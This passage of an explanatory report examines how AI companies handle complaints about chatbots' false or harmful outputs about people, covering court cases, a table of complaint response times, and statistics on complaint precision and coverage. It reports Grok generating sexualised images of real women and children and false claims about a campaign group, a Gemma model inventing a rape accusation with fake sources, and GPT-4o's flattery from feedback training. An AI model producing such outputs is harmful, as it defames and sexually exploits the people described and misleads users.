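German courts have moved faster and required less of complainants. On 6 August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, posted on X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. According to *Campact v. XAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Campact found out because the exchange was public. Campact denied receiving any state money.

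The regional court in Hamburg (LG Hamburg, 2025) banned the statement on 23 September, 48 days after the post appeared. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, and xAI submitted nothing to show this. Under OpenAI's correction procedure, by contrast, the person has to prove the claim false. The court's order covers one post and does not require xAI to change Grok's model.

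A second German case, against Google, concerned two Munich publishers. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search links, said that one of them was known for shady practices when someone searched for its name with the German word for "scam". It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies that a law firm had warned about. Companies have no rights of their own under the GDPR, so the publishers could not send a correction request as Hood or Holmen could.

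In a case before the LG München I (2026), the complainants' lawyers sent Google a formal warning letter on 2 February 2026, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyers then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court granted an injunction on 28 May, 115 days after the letter, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

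By the time of the ruling, the same search gave a different summary, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. That is close to an ideal correction, because it states the truth and explains the mistake. The judgment does not establish whether an engineer wrote a rule to produce the new summary or the system drew on newer web pages.

Google argued that it should be liable only if it failed to act on notice of an obvious violation. The court rejected this argument in principle, and also found that the publishers had given notice twice. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court reasoned that none of the web pages cited in the summary connected the publishers with the other companies, so the publishers had no website to sue. Limiting Google's liability to obvious errors might leave nobody liable for subtle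 ones. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, and held that labeling it as AI-generated did not shift responsibility to the reader.

This goes further than Volokh's proposal, since the company can be responsible from the first false answer. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the ruling is not final and that Google plans to appeal. In September 2025, by contrast, a Frankfurt court ruled against plastic surgeons who objected to an AI Overview about a medical procedure, because it found that the text was not false when read as a whole.

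The Munich court also considered the EU's AI Act, and concluded that it does not affect such claims and only adds another place to complain. Article 85 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to think someone has broken it. The complainant does not have to be the person affected, so a charity or a researcher could report a pattern affecting many people. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision, a correction or compensation. The Act also has no general rule requiring a chatbot's statements about people to be true, so someone in Holmen's position still has a stronger case under the GDPR.

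### The Gemma complaint and the advantage of being well known

On 30 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google publishes for developers. Someone had asked a Gemma model whether she had ever been accused of rape. The model generated a false claim that a state trooper had accused her during a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles that did not exist. She ran for the state senate in 1998, not 1987.

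Within about two days Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. The removal did not fix the fault in the model's weights. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded it kept their copy.

Few people can get a response that quickly. The table compares how long different complainants waited.

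| Complainant | Channel | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Public letter | About 2 days | Google took the model off one website |
| Brian Hood | Threat to sue | Weeks | OpenAI filtered his name |
| Campact | Court | 48 days from the post | Ban on one statement |
| Robby Starbuck (Meta) | Lawsuit | Over 3 months | Settlement and an advisory role |
| Munich publishers | Letter, then court | 115 days | Ban on a list of claims |
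| Dutch complainant | Regulator | 16 months from the request | Copy of data and a promise about future training |

Prominent people seem to get attention sooner. Starbuck's post reached a Google employee on the day he wrote it, while lawyers for two established publishers got an email telling them to use a form. But these are only the cases that became public. A company may fix many complaints from ordinary people within a week without anyone outside hearing about them. The cases also differ in the company and in what the person asked for.

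There is less evidence that famous people get better corrections. Hood's name disappeared from ChatGPT, and Starbuck alleges that Google's errors about him got worse after an employee took up his case. A company under public pressure wants to remove the embarrassing answer quickly, and the fastest ways are to filter out the name or turn off the system. The changes that helped the most people came from regulators with power over the whole product. A complaint from an ordinary person prompted the Canadian investigation, although the privacy commissioners decided its scope.

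Public complaints also tend to be about newsworthy errors. Journalists will report an invented rape accusation against a senator but not a wrong employer in a job applicant's biography, though that mistake may keep her from getting the job.

### Sexualised images

People depicted in fake sexual images need a faster remedy, because the longer the images stay online, the more they can be copied. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress women and sometimes children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

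Many of the people depicted could see the images under their own posts and complained about them. Deleting an image did little good while any user could generate another. On 9 January X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but also made the ability to do so a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

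This change came about two weeks after the flood of images began and applied to the whole service, not just single pictures, but it was incomplete. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. Grok's case suggests that complaints can change a system quickly when the harm is visible, the victims are numerous and governments threaten to act at the same time. It also shows why someone should test a system again after a company announces a fix.

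In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives people a right to have intimate images of themselves removed if they were published without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host user posts have had to provide a removal procedure. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not comply.

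The person does not have to prove who made the image or with which model, so the procedure is much easier than asking an AI company for a correction. But it reveals less about the cause, because the platform deletes the picture and the developer whose model produced it may never hear of the request. A slightly altered version needs a new request, since the duty covers only identical copies. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how often they meet the deadline, so outsiders depend on the platforms and the Commission for any record of how well the Act works.

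An experiment from before the Act shows how much a legal duty can affect whether a platform removes images. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

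The sample is small and comes from a single platform, but a split of 25 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. American copyright law exposes a platform to damages if it ignores a valid notice, whereas X's nudity policy was voluntary. Few affected people could honestly have used the faster copyright form, because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, so the woman shown in a fake nude seldom owns it.

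## How often complaints are right

A developer who wants to learn from complaints needs to know what share of them are correct. The share that a company grants is only a rough guide. In Li Qiwei and colleagues' experiment with fake nudes, for example, X removed images only when the reports alleged a copyright violation, so its decisions do not show which reports were justified.

### What precision depends on

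Suppose a chatbot describes N people, a share e of them inaccurately. Each person described inaccurately complains with probability r. Each person described accurately complains with probability f. They may misremember a date, misread the answer, dislike a true statement or, in some cases, lie.

There are eN people with an error, so the company receives erN correct complaints. The other (1 − e)N people send it (1 − e)fN wrong ones. Precision is the number of correct complaints divided by the number of all complaints, and N cancels out:

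precision = er / (er + (1 − e)f)

The table works this out for a million people, of whom 1 per cent of those with an error complain.

| Share with an error (e) | Chance of a wrong complaint (f) | Correct complaints | Wrong complaints | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 98 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 20 | about 100 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

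Suppose 2 per cent of people are described wrongly, and 1 per cent of them complain, compared with 0.1 per cent of people described accurately. About five complaints in six would then be wrong, because people described accurately outnumber the others by 49 to 1. For most complaints to be correct, people described wrongly would have to be more than 49 times as likely to complain as people described accurately.

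If f stays at 0.01 per cent, cutting the error rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent lowers precision from 67 to 17 per cent, even though complainants behave as before. A company that finds a larger share of complaints are wrong after it improves its model should not conclude that people have become less honest.

An error rate of 50 per cent is realistic when a model has to guess. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model with no information about people's birthdays will get almost all of them wrong, so an obscure person who complains about her date of birth is probably right. A complaint about a senator's date of birth deserves less initial trust, because the right date appears many times in the model's training data. A company should therefore estimate precision separately for different kinds of claim.

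Direct measurements of e, r and f for chatbots are scarce. The best evidence comes from older systems in which people dispute records or decisions about themselves.

### Disputes over credit reports

Three national credit bureaus in the United States hold files on about 200 million people, and lenders use the files to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out how accurate the files are. For the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), researchers invited a random sample of people with credit histories, and 1,001 took part. Each participant went through their reports with a member of the study team, who helped them spot possible errors. Participants then used the ordinary legal process to dispute any that might affect their credit score.

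Of the 1,001 participants, 262 filed a dispute, and the bureaus changed at least one report for 206 of them. That suggests a precision of 79 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit | Disputed | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one change | 262 | 206 | 79% |
| Reports with at least one change | 572 | 399 | 70% |
| Single items | 1,561 | 864 | 55% |
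| People who had every disputed item changed | 262 | 97 | 37% |

A chatbot company would face the same choice between counting letters and counting statements if someone wrote to say that five of its chatbot's statements were false, and only three were. It should count statements, since an engineer has to correct each one separately.

Participants disputed 154 items of the kind a chatbot's biography might contain, such as their address, age or employment, and the bureaus changed 64 per cent of them. They changed 56 per cent of disputed items about loans and other accounts, and 53 per cent of those about debts in collection. Most of the collection disputes came from people who said that the debt was not theirs, which resembles Jeffery Battle's complaint that a chatbot had attributed another man's crimes to him. The bureaus changed only 51 per cent of these items, though one might expect people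 to be right about such things nearly every time. Some participants may not have recognised a debt under the name of the agency collecting it, and the bureaus may have turned down others who were right.

Many of the changes mattered little. Credit scores changed for only 129 people, and for more than half of them the largest change was under 20 points. But 52 people moved into a better risk category, which could get them a cheaper car loan. A correct complaint can be about a trivial error, so a developer also needs to record how serious each error is.

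The study is probably better evidence of what people can find with help than of the complaints a company would normally receive. Only 3.9 per cent of those invited took part, and they had someone to explain the reports to them. The FTC compares its results with an earlier study by PERC, a consulting firm working for the credit industry, in which participants read their reports alone. PERC's participants disputed 5.4 per cent of reports, compared with 19.3 per cent in the FTC's study, but the bureaus changed 86 per cent of the reports they disputed, compared with 70 per cent in the FTC's. Helping people complain may bring in more doubtful complaints as well as more valid ones. The comparison is imperfect because PERC's sample had too many people with high credit scores, who tend to have fewer errors.

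Surveys are of little use for measuring how often complaints are right unless someone checks the complaints. *Almost half of participants in credit checkup study find errors* (Consumer Reports, 2024) reports that 44 per cent of the volunteers who managed to check their credit reports said they had found an error. Nobody tested whether they were right, and people who suspected a problem may have been more likely to volunteer.

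### Why a granted complaint may still be wrong

When someone disputes an item, the credit bureau asks the lender that supplied it to confirm it. If the lender can't, the bureau has to delete the item, even if it is true. The FTC's researchers could not tell which deletions happened this way.

The bureaus also reached different outcomes on 22.6 per cent of the 199 items that participants disputed with two bureaus, and on 30.5 per cent of the 177 items disputed with all three. Where the entries were identical, at least one bureau must have made the wrong decision.

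A complaint can be right even if the correction is refused. The FTC later surveyed 121 people from the study who still had an unresolved dispute. Thirty-seven now accepted that the disputed information was correct, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. The 37 are the clearest evidence of mistaken complaints, since they had nothing to gain by changing their minds. The other 84 may have been right, or may have been unwilling to admit a mistake.

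A little algebra shows how much this uncertainty matters. Let g be the share of complaints that a company grants, a the chance that it grants a correct one, and b the chance that it grants a wrong one. If p is the true precision, then g = pa + (1 − p)b, and so

p = (g − b) / (a − b)

The bureaus changed 55 per cent of disputed items, but that figure alone is not enough to work out how many disputes were correct. If the bureaus granted 80 per cent of the correct disputes and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, then 50 per cent of disputes were correct. If they granted 60 per cent of the correct disputes and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, then 90 per cent were correct.

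A company can estimate a and b by drawing a random sample of complaints, both granted and refused, and checking them thoroughly against documents. This takes far less work than checking every complaint that way. The estimates would leave out complaints that no document can settle, which the company should report separately instead of counting them as wrong.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without human involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases, and that a first review of some of them found it wrong 93 per cent of the time. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud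 in 20,965.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the rest and published its final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The share of bad accusations was roughly half as large when a person had looked at the case, but still very high. Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70 per cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

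None of the people in these 62,784 cases had appealed, so the 70 per cent is an estimate of e, the share of accusations that were wrong, rather than the precision of complaints. With e at 70 per cent, the formula gives high precision under almost any assumption. If wrongly accused people were as likely to complain as fraudsters, 70 per cent of complaints would be correct. If they were ten times as likely, 96 per cent would be.

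Guilty people also deny fraud, but that is a much weaker reason to distrust a denial when most accusations are false. Most were false in Michigan, so officials there would have been wrong to distrust people for denying fraud. A company that knows its system often produces false accusations should therefore give more weight to a denial.

In most of the reversals, the agency still concluded that the person had received too much money, but found that they had not meant to cheat. In those cases, the person would have been right to deny fraud but wrong to deny being overpaid.

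Lack of evidence also explains some of the reversals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in its interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72 per cent of reversals to one faulty method, which averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the method would show her earning $500 every week, including those when she had no work. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. A few of the people it cleared may have been guilty, but the original accusations against them still had no proper basis.

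### Appeals against platform decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts, suspend their account or leave up a post they reported. These decisions are made at enormous scale, many of them by software, and an outside body sometimes checks whether the complainants are right. The complainants are usually users of the platform, though, and often nobody has made a false statement about them.

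According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 per cent. People can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned 52 per cent of the decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The higher rate may mean that people with strong cases persist longer, or that outsiders are more willing than a platform to find the platform wrong.

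Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, shows how much a success rate can differ from precision. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform never sent the content, so the centre found for the user by default. In the cases it could review, it overturned 1,714 decisions and upheld 1,193, so users won 59 per cent. Including the default decisions would raise their success rate to 88 per cent. But a default decision goes the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so it gives no information about precision. In the formula above, a and b would both equal 1, and p could not be calculated.

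*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes a similar gap at User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of all concluded cases, but in 72.1 per cent of those that received a substantive legal review. Among its decisions on restricted content where it had expected the platform to supply the material, 66 per cent rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

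Success also varied widely by subject. When users objected that a platform had left a post up, Appeals Centre Europe sided with them in 70 per cent of hate speech cases, 37 per cent of harassment cases and 31 per cent of misinformation cases. Of these categories, harassment and misinformation are the closest to false statements about people. But the centre judges whether the platform followed its own rules, and a false post can be within those rules, so the low rates don't mean that most people who report falsehoods are mistaken.

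In credit reporting and in the European cases that outsiders reviewed, somewhat more than half of the disputed items or decisions changed, which makes it hard to dismiss complaints as mostly noise. These figures can't be applied directly to chatbots. A chatbot company should expect its own figure to depend on its error rate, how easy it makes complaining, and how it treats cases without evidence.

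### Whether user ratings are more reliable

A thumbs-down from a user is also a complaint, though a much vaguer one. OpenAI considers it useful because it usually means something went wrong. But such ratings helped cause the flattery that led the company to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI believes that the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the model's main training signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it noticed the problem.

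Ratings can be right on average and still bias a model. Random mistakes largely cancel out over millions of ratings, but if most users rate an answer slightly higher because it praises them, those mistakes add up, and training will push the model towards praise. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)*, on improving chatbots that people already use, describes several such biases. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. They often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rewarded the final answer instead. The developers decided not to train directly on a model of these ratings.

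Few users give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* examined a coding assistant whose users rated about 0.6 per cent of their exchanges.

Researchers have also tried to learn from what users write in the conversation, such as "that's wrong" or "great answer". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that some users praised a chatbot for agreeing to a harmful request. Training on the content of negative feedback improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They concluded that such feedback is informative about users but a noisy guide for training.

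Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree, and think the way researchers grade the results is partly to blame. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by replacing the name of one software library with another. They then asked two AI models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. The smaller model fixed 77.9 per cent of the errors with the comment and 42.7 per cent without it. The larger model fixed 95.6 per cent with the comment and 86.3 per cent without it.

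The next test used real conversations in which only the version written with the user's feedback had solved the problem. An AI judge comparing the two versions preferred the corrected one in 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. These figures are less certain, because the automated check for whether a problem had been solved agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations. They still suggest that an AI judge could wrongly reject corrections from affected people. For example, a judge that doesn't know where a woman works could prefer a fluent biography with the wrong employer to a corrected one.

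Even good feedback may apply to only one user. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, it classified 47.9 per cent as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. A correction to a wrong date of birth applies to every user, but someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is not pointing out an error.

Users care about accuracy when they can judge it. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They found that accuracy, as scored by another AI model, mattered more than any other feature of an answer. But they also estimated that 16 per cent of users gave accuracy no weight, and that length and formatting swayed votes.

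In a small fact-check of 50 chatbot responses, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 12 made factual claims and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author, and could go unnoticed. One user took correct answers about COVID vaccine safety for propaganda.

User ratings are therefore good evidence of whether an answer was useful, clear or pleasant to read. They are much weaker evidence about a third person than a complaint from that person is.

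### How far experts agree

Experts are better than ordinary users at judging specialised claims, but they disagree more than the phrase "expert label" suggests. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of cases on which two raters agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two doctors each mark 85 per cent of a weak model's answers as wrong. Even if they marked them at random, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent. If they actually agree on 89 per cent, kappa is only 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

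| Source | Experts and task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions (2026)* | Physicians judging whether clinical answers were correct | κ from 0.56 to 0.66 |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information (2026)* | Two clinicians judging 50 answers to medical questions that lacked patient details | κ of 0.47 |
| *What Users Cannot See (2026)* | Two experts judging emotional support | κ from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the quality judged |
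| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback (2026)* | Three psychiatrists rating 360 mental health answers | Intraclass correlation from 0.09 to 0.30 |

The intraclass correlation in the psychiatrists' study is a similar measure for ratings on a scale, and researchers typically want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they differed on risk and on how directive a chatbot should be, so more careful measurement would not have made them agree.

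Agreement was higher when the question had a right answer. The physicians in the German study agreed on 80 to 89 per cent of answers. If each is right with probability q on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives an accuracy of about 89 to 94 per cent for each physician. That is a good result, but assessors' mistakes may not be independent. For example, two assessors who check a biography against the same inaccurate web page will agree and both be wrong.

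### Errors in expert-written tests

Developers also have experts write test questions with reference answers, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of 2,500 very hard questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review all 2,500. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. The faults included wrong answers, missing assumptions, and flawed explanations and notation.

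In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 98 of an exam's 202 text-only physics questions, the ones that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get wrong on every attempt. In 86 of them, the question or the reference answer was wrong. Even if the other 104 questions were perfect, 43 per cent of the 202 were flawed. After the physicists removed the flawed questions, the model's average score on the exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. In a separate test on the physics of materials, 30 of the 50 questions had faults.

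Other tests have lower known error rates. For *IslamicTurathBench (2026)*, a test on Islamic scholarship, specialists rechecked 462 questions flagged by automated signals and corrected 112 of them, or 3.2 per cent of the whole test. They did not recheck the other questions in that audit, so some errors may remain. The physics figures are high partly because research-level questions are hard to write, and expert labels on simpler questions should be more reliable.

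An expert who disagrees with a model is not always right, and neither is a person who complains about its output, so a developer should ask either one for their reasoning or a source. A person who encloses a birth certificate with her complaint gives better evidence about her date of birth than an expert who marks the date as wrong without explanation.

### What an expert cannot check alone

An expert with access to the right records can check many facts about a person, such as whether a dentist is licensed. For other facts, the expert needs the person's help.

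Some facts are not written down anywhere. Binns knew that he had never spoken to the website that quoted him. If an expert searched for another copy of the quotation and found none, that would not prove that he never said it. A similar search would not settle what someone said in a private conversation, why they left a job, or whether they agreed to the publication of a photograph.

Other facts are in records that outsiders can't see. A hospital will not confirm a patient's diagnosis to an AI company, and an employer may refuse to discuss former staff. The patient or former employee can ask for the record and decide how much of it to share.

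Mix-ups like Jeffery Battle's are the hardest cases, because an assessor may find genuine court papers about the wrong man and confidently approve the error. Battle could supply a date of birth or an address history to distinguish the two men.

Whether the affected person is the best source depends on the question, as Jonathan Turley's denial and the case of the rejected job applicant showed. It usually works best for that person to point out an error and for someone independent to check it.

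| Question | Source best placed to judge it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Is her date of birth, employer or degree correct? | The person described | Certificate or employer's letter |
| Did she say or write these words? | The person described | Recording or original publication |
| Has the system confused her with someone else? | The person described | Details that distinguish the two people |
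| Did she agree to this use of her image? | The person depicted | Any written consent |
| Does she have a licence or a conviction? | Official register or court record | Identifying details from the person |
| Did she do what a disputed accusation alleges? | Court or independent investigator | Testimony and documents from both sides |
| Is a medical, legal or scientific claim correct? | Several experts who judge it separately | Published evidence and a written explanation |
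| Did the answer meet the user's needs? | The user | Whether the user had to ask again |
| Does a hiring system treat groups unequally? | Researcher or auditor | Applications that differ only in the name |
| Should a true but old fact stay available? | Regulator or court | Public interest weighed against harm to the person |

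## Errors that nobody reports

Even the person best placed to recognise an error can't report it if she never learns of it, and many people who do learn of an error never complain. Both reduce coverage, the share of real errors that lead to a complaint.

### From an error to a complaint

After a chatbot generates a false claim about someone, several things have to happen before the company receives a complaint. The table follows 20,000 errors, each about a different person, using made-up probabilities. Each probability applies only to the people who got past the previous step.

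| Step | Chance of passing | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes an error about the person | | 20,000 |
| The person learns of it | 10% | 2,000 |
| She recognises it as an AI error | 80% | 1,600 |
| She knows where to report it | 50% | 800 |
| She thinks a report is worthwhile | 50% | 400 |
| She completes the process | 50% | 200 |

Coverage is the product of the five probabilities: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. If everyone who learned of an error reported it, coverage would still be only 10 per cent. In this example, 18,000 of the 19,800 missing complaints are missing because people never found out what the chatbot had generated, and a better complaint form would not help them.

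Someone who does come across the error may blame the wrong party. The website that misquoted Binns did not attribute its text to an AI, so a reader might have blamed a careless journalist.

Patients who suffer side effects from a medicine often don't know where to report them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which patients were unaware of the reporting systems or confused about how they worked. Those who did report often wanted to spare other patients the same experience.

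*Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) treats a complaint about fraud as a public good, because the complainant spends the time and other people get much of the benefit. It cites a finding that only 5 per cent of American fraud victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit organisation that takes complaints about companies. Yet *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) reports that victims complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45 per cent of cases. Many victims evidently complain, but not to a body that collects complaints. Similarly, a woman who tells a prospective employer that a chatbot got her career wrong has solved her own problem without the developer learning of the error.

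A person whom an AI describes inaccurately has more to gain from a correction than most fraud victims have from reporting the fraud, since a false claim about their career can lose them a job. But few people would report an error as small as a wrong middle name if they had to send the company their passport to get it corrected.

The last step is the easiest for a company to improve. In October 2020 the FTC redesigned its website for reporting fraud. It cut the process from seven steps to two and let people tell their story at the start instead of in the sixth step. Completed online complaints rose by 28 per cent in the following month. Grosz and Raval found no increase in visitors to the site, so the rise came from more people finishing the complaints they had started.

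### Why a count of complaints is not an error rate

The number of correct complaints depends on three quantities:

correct complaints = answers about people × error rate × coverage

If a company receives 200 correct complaints, its chatbot may have made 20,000 errors of which people reported 1 per cent, or 2,000 of which they reported 10 per cent, and the company cannot tell which from the complaints alone. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of answers adjusts for a growing number of users, but the result still depends on both the error rate and the share of errors that people report.

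An easier form could raise the number of complaints from 200 to 256 without any change in the model, if it had the same effect as the FTC's redesign. If the error rate also fell by a fifth, the company would receive about 205 complaints and might conclude that nothing had improved.

Publicity can have a much larger effect. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports of side effects a month before any news coverage of patients' complaints, and 79 a month while the story was on television. Patients were taking the same drug throughout. The paper attributes the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms or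 blame the drug for ordinary ones.

A news story about a chatbot's false accusation could lead thousands of people to type their own names into the chatbot. Unlike the New Zealand coverage, such a story might reveal many errors that were there all along. A rise in complaints afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the model has got worse, even if every complaint is correct.

Changes in the law can also raise the number of reports. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* links the growth in the European Union's drug-reaction database mainly to non-serious reports from patients and other non-professionals, following legal changes that took effect in 2012. A company that starts a complaints procedure to comply with Britain's new duty should likewise expect more complaints about the same number of errors.

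### Who complains

To measure coverage, a researcher needs to know how many people had a reason to complain. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Raval, an economist at the FTC, found nine American fraud cases in which the companies' customer databases listed the victims, and compared those lists with the complaints that agencies and the Better Business Bureau had received.

| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
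|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | About $40 to $90 |
| WinFixer (computer security scans) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | About $60 |
| Money-transfer scams | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | About $500 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunities) | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | About $2,800 |

The unnamed company had about 16 times as many complaints as MoneyNow but more than 6,800 times as many victims. Victims seem more likely to complain when their losses are large, though the cases differed in other ways too. Complaint counts therefore make it easy to underestimate errors that do a little harm to many people.

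Relative to the number of victims, complaints also fell by 61 per cent as the share of black residents in a postal area rose from zero to 100 per cent, and by 43 per cent for Hispanic residents. The gap did not narrow when victims had lost thousands of dollars and had good reason to find out how to complain, which suggests that not knowing how was not the main cause. Raval thinks lower social trust is a better explanation. Distrust of government alone would not explain the gap, since complaints to the Better Business Bureau, which is not a government body, showed a similar pattern. The study compares areas rather than individuals, so it cannot show which residents stayed silent.

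One remedy is to give more weight to complaints from places where victims seldom complain. Complaints from majority-black areas needed about twice the weight of those from a typical area. Heavily black communities had only a slightly higher complaint rate than communities with few black residents, but after weighting, their estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high. A chatbot company could use the same method only if it already knew how often different groups complain about real errors, and the method could not correct for a group that sends no complaints.

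A company can learn something from complaints without knowing exactly what share of errors gets reported. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who might have been harmed. Suppose teachers are 10 per cent of the people a chatbot describes but send 17.5 per cent of the complaints. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If teachers send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per error as people in general, they must suffer errors at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as people in general.

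When the researchers tested this method on real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data. But it can easily miss people who rarely complain. If a group is half as likely as others to report an error, it has to suffer twice as many errors to send its proportionate share of complaints.

### Learning from duplicate reports

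Cities have a similar problem with fallen trees and potholes, because a neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems or may have residents who don't report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeated reports of the same incident to tell these two cases apart.

1. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists, but not when it began. The researchers start the clock at that report and leave it out of the count.
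2. They count later reports of the same tree by other people until an inspector or work crew deals with it, or until a set limit such as 100 days.
3. For all similar incidents, they divide the total number of later reports by the total number of days on the clock. This gives the reporting rate, λ.
4. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait between an incident and its first report is 1/λ.

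If three fallen trees are tracked for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receive two, one and three later reports, then λ is 6/60, or 0.1 reports a day, and the average wait for a report is ten days. Counting the first reports too would raise λ to 0.15, which is too high because trees that nobody reported are missing from the data.

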